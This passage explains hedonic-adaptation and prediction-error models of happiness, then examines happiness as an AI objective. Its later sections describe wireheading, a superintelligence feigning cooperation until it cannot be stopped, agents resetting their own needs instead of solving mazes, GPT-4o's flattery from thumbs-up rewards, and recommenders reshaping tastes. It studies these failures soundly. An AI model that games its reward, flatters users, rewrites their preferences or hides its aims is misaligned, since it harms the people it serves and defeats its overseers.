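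When conditions persist from one season to the next, a fruit gatherer's last harvest is a good guide to her next one. In the simplest example, the last harvest therefore becomes the new threshold, and she is happy only if she beats it. On average she is equally happy every season, however much fruit she has gathered in the past. Her neighbours' harvests also matter, because they show how much of her own success was due to the weather.

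The argument shows that, given the two limits, happiness would guide choices better if it adapted, but not that human happiness adapts for this reason. Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein suggested that adaptation may also protect people from staying in extreme emotional states.

### A baseline that moves

Computer scientists use a similar idea in reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. The agent's value estimate is a forecast of the total reward still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If the expected reward is 3 and the agent receives 5, the error is +2 and the agent raises its forecast. If the expected reward is 5 and the agent receives 5, the error is zero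 and the forecast doesn't change.

The simplest model of a fading pleasure treats felt happiness as an error of this kind. Let r be the reward in some period and b the baseline, meaning the reward that the person has come to expect. Felt happiness is r − b. After each period the baseline moves part of the way towards the latest reward:

b′ = b + λ(r − b)

Here b′ is the next baseline, and λ is the speed of adaptation, which is more than 0 and at most 1. Suppose the chemist is used to a reward of 5 a month from her old laboratory, the new one gives her 10, and λ is 0.5.

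| Month | Reward | Baseline | Felt happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.375 | 0.625 |

Her happiness halves every month and adds up to 10, however long she keeps the laboratory. If she later has to go back to the old one, her happiness will be −5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on, which adds up to −10 and cancels the gain.

The same thing happens with any sequence of rewards:

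1. In each period the baseline changes by λ times the happiness felt, so the happiness felt is the change in the baseline divided by λ.
2. Over many periods, the changes add up to the final baseline minus the starting one. Total happiness is therefore (final baseline − starting baseline) ÷ λ.
3. If rewards stay within fixed limits and the baseline starts within them, it can never leave them, because each new baseline lies between the old one and the latest reward.
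4. Total happiness therefore has a maximum, and the average per period tends to zero as the number of periods grows.

If rewards run from 0 to 10 and λ is 0.5, nobody can accumulate more than 20 units of happiness, which is an average of at most 0.02 a month over a thousand months. Slower adaptation raises this limit but doesn't remove it. With λ at 0.1, the new laboratory would give the chemist 50 units instead of 10. To stay happy, she would need rewards that kept rising. With λ at 0.5, an increase of 0.5 every month would eventually hold her happiness at 1. People who start with a low baseline and finish with a high one accumulate the most happiness, which fits Brickman and Campbell's remark about unhappy childhoods.

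If this model of pleasure were accurate, Bentham's sum would be close to zero per year for almost any long life, good or bad. The evidence from life events shows that the model is too simple, since most people feel better than neutral and some never recover from a severe disability. Adding a constant to felt happiness would explain the first finding, but the second requires incomplete adaptation. For instance, if felt happiness were r − 0.8b, the chemist would settle at 1 in the old laboratory and at 2 in the new one.

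### Happiness in a gambling game

*A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people's happiness depends on prediction errors. 26 people were each given £20 and made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. By the end they had an average of £28.51, but their average happiness had not changed significantly (it was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end).

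The following equation predicted the ratings better than the alternatives the researchers tried:

Happiness = w₀ + w₁(certain rewards) + w₂(expected values of gambles) + w₃(prediction errors)

The w's are weights that differ from person to person, and each bracket is a sum over past choices, with older ones counting for less. For a typical participant, a pound won five choices ago had 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. Winning nothing made people less happy if they could have won £2 and happier if they could have lost £2. The first weight, w₀, is a constant that doesn't depend on the game. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, which uses the same equation, interprets it as the person's baseline happiness. With this constant, happiness would tend towards a personal set point instead of zero.

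The results differ from the simple model in that choosing a gamble with good prospects made people happier straight away, even when they never saw the outcome. When they did see it, their high expectations made it less pleasing, and this second effect was larger. People who lower their expectations to avoid disappointment therefore lose some pleasure beforehand.

Rutledge and his colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. According to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, a preregistered 2021 replication mostly confirmed the results. But the sums were small and the feelings lasted minutes. A marriage or a new laboratory is very different, and people might get used to those for other reasons.

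A later experiment more directly supports the idea that such feelings are tied to learning. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed a random prize for each car, but people had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Their happiness depended more on whether a win was surprising than on whether the prize was larger than expected. They could use a surprising win, but not the size of the prize, to improve their estimate of each car's chances in the next race.

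The brain evidence is less clear. In the 2014 study, activity in a region that receives dopamine signals predicted later happiness ratings, but Rutledge and his colleagues couldn't show that this activity explained the link between prediction errors and happiness. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that a drug that raised dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness. This is a little surprising, given the evidence that dopamine increases wanting without increasing liking.

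### Happiness as good news

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, go further and define an agent's happiness as its prediction error. Their version also covers changes in the forecast:

happiness = reward now + γ × (new value estimate) − (old value estimate)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In one of their examples, Mary is on a budget flight when an attendant gives her a free drink. Then she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but she now expects a much worse future, so overall she is unhappy. If she had been certain from the start that the plane would crash, the announcement would barely change her expectations, and she would be pleased about the drink.

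Daswani and Leike have a good reason not to equate happiness with reward. Adding 100 to every reward an agent can get doesn't change which actions are best, and it would be odd if it made the agent much happier. They prove that an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because only luck can surprise it, and good and bad luck cancel out on average. An agent that is still learning can also be happy because it underestimates what it will get. But this pessimism can make it miss out on larger rewards. In another of their examples, an agent that expects the worst never tries an action that loses 1 unit of reward at first and then leads to a reward of 2 at every later step.

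They also tried their definition on the data from the phone game. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for the equation of Rutledge and his colleagues. But a model in which happiness was just the sum of recent rewards, with no role for expectations, did about as well, at 0.59. The average choice in the game was worth close to nothing, so a reward and a surprise were nearly the same thing, and the phone data don't provide much evidence that happiness depends on expectations. Better evidence comes from a smaller laboratory experiment in which Rutledge and his colleagues hid half of the gambles' outcomes. This let them separate the two effects of expectation, and they found that people were less happy with a given win if they had expected more.

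### Agents that are hard to please

Whether a designer would want an agent with shifting standards is easier to test, since one can build the agents and compare them. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, distinguish the objective reward, which measures how well an agent does its task, from the subjective reward, from which it learns. They built the subjective reward from three parts:

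f = w₁·Objective + w₂·Expect + w₃·Compare

Dubey and colleagues gave an agent a subjective reward made up of three weighted components. The first, Objective, is the task reward r. The second, Expect, is r minus the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, so it shrinks as the agent gets used to a reward. The third, Compare, is r − ρ, where ρ is a fixed aspiration level. They searched for the weights that led the agent to earn the most task reward, regardless of how much subjective reward it received.

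In the first test, the agent had 2,500 steps in a grid of 49 squares with walls, traps and one square of food. Every step on the food earned 1 unit, and the agent could stay there after finding it. The best agent that learned only from Compare, with an aspiration level of 0.9, earned 2,097 units on average. The best standard agent, which learned only from Objective, earned 1,322.

The comparing agent did better because it left empty squares sooner. All squares start with an estimated value of zero. A standard agent gets zero when it visits an empty square, so that square looks no worse than one it has never tried, and the agent wanders at random. The comparing agent gets −0.9 there, so unvisited squares look better and it moves on to them. On the food it gets only 0.1, but that is enough to keep it there. If the aspiration level were −0.1, the agent would get 0.1 on every empty square, so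 it would have no reason to look further and would probably never find the food.

This is a better argument for dissatisfaction than for adaptation, because the aspiration level in this test never changed. The agent that learned only from Expect, which does adapt, earned 1,447 units, not much more than the standard agent. Adaptation was more useful when the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. The standard agent then earned 840 units, the Expect agent 1,483, the Compare agent 2,669, and an agent with both Expect and Compare 2,846. The standard agent had learned such a high estimate of the old square's value that it stayed there long after the food had gone, while the agents with lower estimates left sooner.

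High aspirations didn't always help. When the agent had to choose among ten slot machines that paid nearly the same, comparing payouts with its aspirations earned it nothing extra and lowered its subjective reward. When the payouts kept changing, the agent that earned the most had steadily rising aspirations, and its subjective reward fell as its earnings grew. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) found a similar conflict in a simpler grid with moving food, after adding a "pain" signal to the subjective reward. An agent with a nearly constant pain signal earned more than one whose pain came and went (4,215 units compared with 3,814), but the higher earner's total "well-being", as they defined it, was negative.

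A designer may have better options, though. On slot machines whose payouts were fixed and clearly different, a standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about each machine did better than any of the comparing agents. Dissatisfaction seems most useful to simple learners that can't track their uncertainty, and evolution may have been limited to learners like that.

### Goals that lose their pull

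The agents in these grids had one goal, set by someone else. People choose many of their own goals, and in *Subjective functions* (2025), the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman suggests that prediction errors could explain how. Suppose an agent can choose which situation to count as its goal, and gets a reward of 1 for being in it. If it chose goals only to maximise reward, it would keep picking the nearest easy one. Gershman proposes that it should instead choose the goal with the highest expected prediction error, meaning the total of the future errors it can expect, with later ones counting for less.

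This total has a simple form. Each error contains a new forecast with a plus sign and the previous forecast with a minus sign. When the errors are added up, every forecast except the first cancels out, provided that the agent doesn't revise its forecasts in the meantime. What remains is

expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

If solving a maze is really worth 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 0.2, the maze has a pull of 0.7. Once the agent learns the way out and its estimate rises to 0.9, the pull is zero. An impossible maze also has no pull if the agent knows it is impossible, since both values are zero. The agent is therefore drawn to goals that it can reach but hasn't yet learned how to reach. The chemist's loss of interest in her element after finding it would be an example of this.

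An agent that sets its own goals could cheat by counting every situation as rewarding, but it would gain nothing lasting. With a reward of 1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, the true value of any situation would be 100. Once the agent had learned this, its estimate would also be 100, and the expected prediction error would be zero. The agent could try to keep its estimates low by learning more slowly, but Gershman points out that it would then earn less reward.

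That second defence works only if the agent also cares about reward itself, and Gershman offers a version in which it does. The pull of a goal is then its true value minus part of the estimate, so a goal worth 100 might keep a pull of 20 even after the agent knows all about it. This explains why people still prefer good things they are used to. But counting everything as rewarding would also be worth 20 to the agent, so it is only partly protected against deceiving itself. Gershman suggests that people may differ in how much weight they give to reward itself, and so in how prone they are to self-deception.

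Gershman hasn't yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm, so it isn't clear how well such an agent would learn. Related experiments in Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) give some reason for caution. The agents earned reward by relieving built-up needs, and their total reward also had a ceiling. They solved a maze task in 71 of 80 runs normally, but in only 2 of 80 when they could reset their needs at will.

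### Whether anything is felt

None of these models requires feeling. A spreadsheet can calculate r − b, and nobody thinks it is disappointed when the result is negative. Daswani and Leike explicitly set consciousness aside, and Dubey and colleagues call subjective reward "happiness" only as a loose comparison with people. Rayo and Becker mean felt happiness, but their argument would work just as well for an unconscious signal that ranked the trees.

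Even in people, who do have feelings, it matters which part of the model corresponds to pleasure. Daswani and Leike equate pleasure with the reward and happiness with the prediction error. If they are right, the chemist's laboratory may give her as much pleasure in December as in March, although it no longer makes her happy in their sense. A hedonist who counts pleasure would then have no reason to say that her gain had disappeared. Dubey and colleagues also admit to blurring the distinction between wanting and liking. The chemist might start a new project if she merely stopped wanting more of the old one, and she could still enjoy what she had.

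The models also can't show which reward level feels neutral. Since adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, creatures that felt wonderful on average and creatures that felt terrible on average could make equally good choices. Evolution selects for the choices, so the usefulness of adaptation gives a hedonist no reason to expect the average feeling to be neutral or even pleasant.

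## Happiness as the objective of an optimising system

A designer could make happiness the goal of a machine, though it was never the goal of evolution. Designers build or train an optimising system to maximise a quantity called its objective function. Hedonism seems to offer a simple one, since Bentham's sum contains only pleasure and pain. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine giving this goal to a genie with enormous power and no common sense. They think it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasant experience possible.

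The genie stands for a "machine superoptimizer", a system that is extremely good at achieving its goals and need not be conscious. Nobody has built anything so powerful. But weaker systems, such as chatbots trained on their users' ratings, already go wrong when the measure their designers chose differs from what the designers wanted.

### What each theory would reward

A designer would have to define happiness as something a machine can measure, and each theory suggests a different definition.

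| What counts | What the system must measure | A cheap way to score highly |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure as a felt quality | How pleasant each experience feels | Make one easily supplied experience as pleasant as possible |
| Pleasure as an attitude | How pleased people are, and about what | Make everyone ecstatic about something they will always believe |
| Satisfied desire | What people want, how much, and whether they have it | Make people want only what they already have |
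| Truth-adjusted pleasure | How pleased people are, and whether what pleases them is true | Make everyone ecstatic about a simple truth |

Muehlhauser and Helm follow neuroscientists who describe pleasure as a gloss that certain parts of the brain add to sensations. A system could use drugs or surgery to add this gloss to everything people feel, but it might be easier to add it to a single experience, such as lying still on the ground. Dopamine seems to drive wanting more than liking, so if a designer told the system to maximise the brain's dopamine signal, people could end up with overwhelming cravings and little pleasure, a failure even by Bentham's hedonistic standard.

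If pleasure is an attitude, the system must also give people something to be pleased about, though not necessarily a friend or a discovery. Feldman's truth-adjusted theory would discourage the system from making people happy about imaginary things, but would not stop it from making everyone permanently ecstatic that two and two make four. Adjusting the value of pleasure for how much its object deserves it might prevent this, but someone would then have to specify which objects deserve to please people, and the system might still have everyone spend their lives admiring the most deserving one.

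Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a superoptimizer told to satisfy people's desires could do so more easily by changing the desires. One person's desires are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict, so no world could satisfy them all as they stand. The system could satisfy everyone, however, by making them want only to lie on the ground. A system told only to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill all humans.

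These shortcuts require a system that can alter brains or, in the last case, kill everyone. A weaker system might tell jokes or help people find better jobs because it has no easier way to raise its score. Its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

### Wireheading

Wireheading is obtaining a pleasure or reward signal directly, without the conditions it normally indicates. Olds's rats did this by pressing a lever. An artificial system might do it to people or to itself.

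In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a system told to make people happy that implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. He calls this perverse instantiation, because the system achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers never considered. A discussion of the book on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains why he doubts that adding exceptions to the goal would solve the problem. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces in a grin. If the programmers forbade it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

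One might object that such a clever machine would know that nobody meant this. Today's language models can explain why people don't want permanent electrodes. Bostrom replies that the machine could understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. It might use this understanding to appear cooperative until nobody could stop it. This is a good reply if programmers write the goal directly into the system, but it is less clear that it applies to a system that learns its goals from human language and feedback. Critics such as Richard Loosemore have argued that the worry assumes a particular kind of AI.

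Electrodes might also fail by the hedonist's own standard. If Bostrom's machine measured its success by how eagerly people asked for more current, it might mainly stimulate their wanting system and give them little pleasure.

A system can wirehead itself if it can change the number it is trying to maximise. Metoyer's agents did something similar, and stopped solving mazes once they could reset their needs at will. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent system would still seek resources to keep its reward at the maximum after reaching it. Giving the system a fixed reward target might not help, since it could never be completely certain that it had reached the target and might keep gathering resources to check. The IEET discussion leaves open how seriously to take such possibilities.

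Animals may have some protection against deceiving themselves in this way. As Gershman points out, a creature that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive for long. Designers can't rely on natural selection to remove machines with similar faults before they do damage.

### Leaving one value out

Yudkowsky thinks happiness would be an unsafe goal however it was worded, because people value many other things for their own sake. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* he lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship, and says that none of his basic values reduces to another. He also cares how people come to be happy, and would think less of a happy future arranged by a hidden manipulator than of one people had reached by their own efforts.

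In a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that leaving out even one value could be disastrous. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. People value many things for their own sake, and no short rule generates the whole list.
2. A powerful optimiser will sacrifice anything its objective omits in order to get more of what the objective includes.
3. Some omissions would destroy almost everything people care about.
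4. Therefore an objective that is nearly right could produce a nearly worthless future.

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who share almost all human values but hardly get bored. They might use most of their computers to replay a single wonderful experience with tiny variations. He compares missing one value to getting one of the ten digits of his phone number wrong, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to him.

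The comparison may exaggerate the danger, because the harm from omitting a value depends on how values combine. Suppose a system can divide 100 units of effort between pleasure and contact with reality, but its objective includes only pleasure, so it puts all 100 into pleasure. If the true value of the outcome is pleasure multiplied by contact with reality, an even split is worth 50 × 50 = 2,500, while the system's choice is worth 100 × 0 = 0. If the true value is instead the sum of their square roots, an even split is worth about 14 and the system's choice is worth 10, so the omission loses less than a third of the value. Yudkowsky believes a discovery needs both truth and joy to have its full value, which is closer to multiplication, but other values might simply add up.

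Readers raised further objections in the essay's comments, on the LessWrong page *What is human morals and metamorals?*. One pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue judged positions by a function with 8,000 parts, but anyone who knew it was meant to win at chess could reconstruct what mattered. Human values might likewise be implementation details of a simpler goal. A hedonist could say that friendship and novelty are on Yudkowsky's list only because they have been reliable sources of pleasure. Another reader replied that if Deep Blue had loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, it would not have cared that its programmers wanted only to win. This is much the same disagreement as the one over Silverstein's explanation of why people value reality.

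Machines might also develop something like boredom without having it as a basic value, because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options. But Yudkowsky expects most optimisers to explore only as much as they need, then repeat the best option they have found. The comparing agent in Dubey's grid did this when it found the food and stayed there. Other commenters thought a dull future was likely only if one system gained complete control, since competing systems would have to keep changing.

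Whether the first premise is true depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia-style article, acknowledges that nobody can establish the premise conclusively without settling such questions. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's long list of goods, which has no obvious short formula. The list is some evidence against hedonism, but a hedonist will say that most of the items are causes of pleasure.

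### A world of pure pleasure

A consistent hedonistic utilitarian can say that the genie's universe would be the best possible one:

1. Only pleasure and pain make lives go better or worse.
2. The best world has the greatest total of pleasure minus pain.
3. Tiny minds in constant bliss would produce a greater total than ordinary people could with the same resources.
4. Therefore a world of such minds would be best.

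Nobody in this world would be lonely, bored or afraid of death, so its defenders can say that it looks bleak to outsiders because they mistakenly imagine being bored there. Few of Inglis's participants wanted a future of constant highs, but none of them had lived in one. Mill would have wanted to ask people who had experienced both kinds of life, but no such people exist.

A hedonist about wellbeing who isn't a utilitarian can reject the second premise and object to replacing existing people with happier minds. If, as Bramble claims, repeated pleasures add nothing to a life, each mind would benefit only from its first time through the loop. The most efficient plan might then be to create vast numbers of minds that last only a moment, which is hardly more appealing than creating minds that repeat the same pleasure.

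The third premise should worry even someone who likes the conclusion, because nobody knows how small a mind can be and still feel anything. If the system got this wrong, it could replace all human pleasure with machinery that felt nothing and still get an excellent score.

### Moving the baseline or the scale

Adaptation provides further ways to raise the score. Suppose a system's objective is happiness above a moving baseline. Take the chemist again, with a new laboratory worth 10 a month, a starting baseline of 5 and an adaptation speed of 0.5. The system could increase her total for the first year without improving the laboratory at all:

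| What the system does | Her happiness over twelve months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Lowers her baseline to 0 before the scoring starts | 20 |
| Slows her adaptation from 0.5 to 0.01 | 57 |
| Returns her baseline to 5 every month | 60 |

The system could lower her starting baseline by depriving her of equipment the year before, if nobody counted her misery that year. It might keep resetting the baseline to 5 by making her forget she had ever got used to anything better. A system that could only choose when to reward her would do well to start low and improve things gradually. People seem to like gradual improvement. Gershman cites experiments in which they preferred rising payments to falling ones even when the rising payments totalled less.

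If felt pleasure is reward minus baseline, a hedonist has no reason to call slower adaptation cheating, because the chemist would really feel better. But slower adaptation might also lead her to make worse choices. If adaptation helps people notice which options are better, someone who remained thrilled with an adequate laboratory might never look for a better one.

The system could also raise reported happiness without making anyone feel better, by shifting the scale on which people report it. By hiding how well other people live, it could persuade someone that the best life anyone could hope for is quite modest. Each step on her scale might then shrink to 0.6 of its former size, and she would give a 10 to the same satisfaction she used to rate 6.

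A designer might try to correct for this by asking people to rate their past lives on their present scale, as Prati and Senik did. But the system could then raise its score by making people remember the past as worse than it was.

### Inputs that AI models prefer

Researchers have already optimised inputs to satisfy the preferences that AI models express. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures "functional wellbeing", meaning behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. The researchers asked 56 language models to choose between pairs of experiences, such as different conversations with users. They then fitted a score to each experience so that the scores best explained the choices. They also collected the models' ratings of their own wellbeing and gave them a way to end conversations. The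 measures agreed more closely in larger models.

The researchers then searched for inputs that would score as highly as possible, which they called euphorics. For images, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted every pixel slightly to raise the model's preference. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, reports that one model's score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near 4.5. The images still looked like noise to people, but the models described kittens, baby pandas, smiling families and a Buddha in a garden.

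Three models had to choose repeatedly between four options, with no advance information about what each led to. They picked the option that showed these images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. An image made for one model had little or no effect on another.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to find text descriptions that models preferred. One describes sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. The Center for AI Safety reports that in contrived settings models chose such text over saving a human life. In its newsletter, the Center adds that models preferred cosy afternoons to curing cancer, and warns that "blindly maximizing AI preferences" is unlikely to produce outcomes people want.

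The experiments show how far an optimised input can be from anything its designers would consider valuable. They are much weaker evidence about pleasure. The text describes grass under bare feet, which a language model can't feel, so whatever led the models to choose it was not the pleasure of standing on grass. The choices were also hypothetical, and no lives depended on them. The image experiment is better because the models' choices had consequences, but it showed only that they kept choosing the images. That doesn't prove they liked the images, just as a rat pressing a lever thousands of times for an electric current doesn't prove that it likes the current.

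Ren's best evidence of something more general is that other measures changed even though the researchers optimised only the choices. Models that saw the images rated their own wellbeing at 6.5 out of 7 instead of 5.3, and their writing became more cheerful. This suggests that the measures have a common cause. But if a model interprets noise as pandas and happy families, it might write more cheerfully for that reason alone. In *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo says that a model's apparent feelings might belong to the helpful character it is playing.

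Other studies cast doubt on whether such preferences are stable. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, using five question formats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, only 12.4% of the variation in preferences between models held across formats, and the rest depended on the format. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that some models' stated preferences matched their behaviour, but that their answers to questions about their own wellbeing often changed with the wording.

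Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, suggest checking whether several measures agree and whether they predict behaviour in a new setting. They found that rejecting the answers of Google's Gemma 3 model made it express more frustration and break rules more often. Training it on its own narrated solutions made it express less frustration. Because training can change what a model expresses, a designer needs to know whether it has also changed whatever those expressions were evidence of. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore propose giving the trained and untrained models identical conversation histories and seeing whether they still behave differently. A difference can show that the training changed more than the conversation, but not that either model feels anything.

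How much that matters depends on one's theory of wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems may have wellbeing without being conscious. A desire theorist could accept this if the systems really have desires. Someone who thinks pleasure is a feeling will first want to know whether the systems feel anything, and the Center for AI Safety takes no position on that.

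### What users approve of

Companies have more experience of optimising for people's approval. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seemed to have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

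Optimising for immediate approval fails even if pleasure is all that matters. A thumbs-up is some evidence that an answer gave someone pleasure, but it doesn't show how long the pleasure will last. If someone is told that their business plan is brilliant and then goes bankrupt following it, Bentham would count the pleasure of the praise and subtract the misery of the bankruptcy.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in *RLHS*. They trained AI shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers, who gave it either immediately or after seeing how their purchases turned out. Immediate feedback encouraged the assistants to give customers good news, even when it was misleading. Assistants trained on the later feedback were better at helping people get what they wanted, and people who tried them were more satisfied.

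Later judgment can't correct a mistake that the user never discovers. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. They gave lower ratings than usual when they seemed to have acted on distorted values or let the model act for them. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. These users resemble the woman who never learns that her friends are pretending. A strict hedonist can object only if the false beliefs eventually make the users or someone else less happy.

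### Recommenders and changing tastes

A recommender, the kind of program that chooses which videos or songs to show someone, can influence what that person likes. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, built simple models of this influence. They represented a user's tastes as a list of numbers, π, and each piece of content as another list, v. The user's rating depends on how well the two match. In their version of hedonic adaptation, tastes drift back towards a fixed baseline π̄:

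new π = π + γ(π̄ − π)

Here γ is the speed of the drift, between 0 and 1. Suppose Alice's baseline liking for sport is −1, a recent enthusiasm has raised it to 3, and γ is 0.5. Her liking falls to 1, then to 0, then to −0.5, whatever the recommender shows her. Recommendations cannot change Alice's baseline, whereas in the model for the chemist's laboratory the baseline moved towards recent rewards.

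Her tastes can still change in other ways. Psychologists have found that people often come to like things by seeing them repeatedly, an effect they call mere exposure. Curmei and colleagues modelled this as a drift towards whatever the recommender shows, new π = π + γ(v − π). If exposure is ten times as strong as adaptation, a recommender that keeps showing Alice sport, with v equal to 1, can eventually hold her liking at about 0.82. Her liking would drift back to −1 only if the recommender stopped showing her sport.

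Curmei and colleagues simulated users whose tastes changed only through mere exposure, and tested a recommender that kept pushing those tastes in the direction they were already moving. It did better than a standard recommender on both of the usual measures, ratings and variety of viewing, but did so partly by changing what users liked. When the simulated users had fixed tastes, it did worse than the standard one.

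These were simulations, and Curmei and colleagues did not claim that their equations fitted real users. They based the adaptation model partly on the 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims, and repeated the common misreading that it found negligible effects. A designer who believed in complete adaptation might wrongly conclude that nothing a recommender does can harm anyone for long.

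### What else to optimise

Some researchers would define the objective over states of the world instead of a reward signal. Muehlhauser and Helm have this kind of system in mind because a system that learns only to maximise reward may take control of the reward signal. If a system's goal is that the chemist has found an element, changing a number in its own memory doesn't achieve the goal. But "everyone is feeling intense pleasure" is also a state of the world, so a system designed this way may still wirehead people even if it doesn't wirehead itself.

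A designer could put friendship, knowledge and achievement into the objective as well. This would raise the same difficulties as objective list theories. Someone would have to decide what belongs on the list and how much of one item makes up for the loss of another. If the list left out enjoyment, the system might give people friends and knowledge that they took no pleasure in.

Another proposal, associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to build machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that an action would be worth 10 to the chemist and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If she knows which is true and the machine lets her decide, the expected value is 6, because she will stop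 the action if it would harm her.

The calculation assumes that her answer reflects what is good for her. But people can want things that turn out not to be good for them, and a machine that can change her preferences could make her approve. Russell's proposal therefore shares some of the problems of desire theories. A designer could also make the system uncertain about which theory of wellbeing is correct. Such a system would have reason to favour outcomes that both hedonists and their critics think good, such as people enjoying real friendships, over outcomes that only hedonists would welcome.

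Muehlhauser and Helm recommend considered preferences, roughly what people would want if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had proposed a version in which an AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want under such conditions. Considered preferences could rule out satisfying people by rewriting their desires, if they would object to this on reflection. They also take account of mistakes like choosing a house for its location and forgetting about the housemates.

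Considered preferences are much like the verdicts of Mill's experienced judges, and they have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as being well informed and thinking carefully. A designer who assumed that no careful thinker would choose the experience machine would be building in an answer to Nozick's question. And if most people would choose constant bliss after enough reflection, a system that optimised for considered preferences would have to provide it.

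OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is less theoretical. The version of October 2026 is based on faithfulness to human intent. Models are meant to serve what people value, within limits set by the company and subject to human oversight, and ordinarily to treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. This is closer to a desire theory than to hedonism, and like a desire theory it has trouble with people who ask for things that will disappoint them. But honesty and human agency are separate values in the document, so a model that followed it would have a reason not to make the chemist happy by falsely telling her that she had discovered an element, even if she would never find out.
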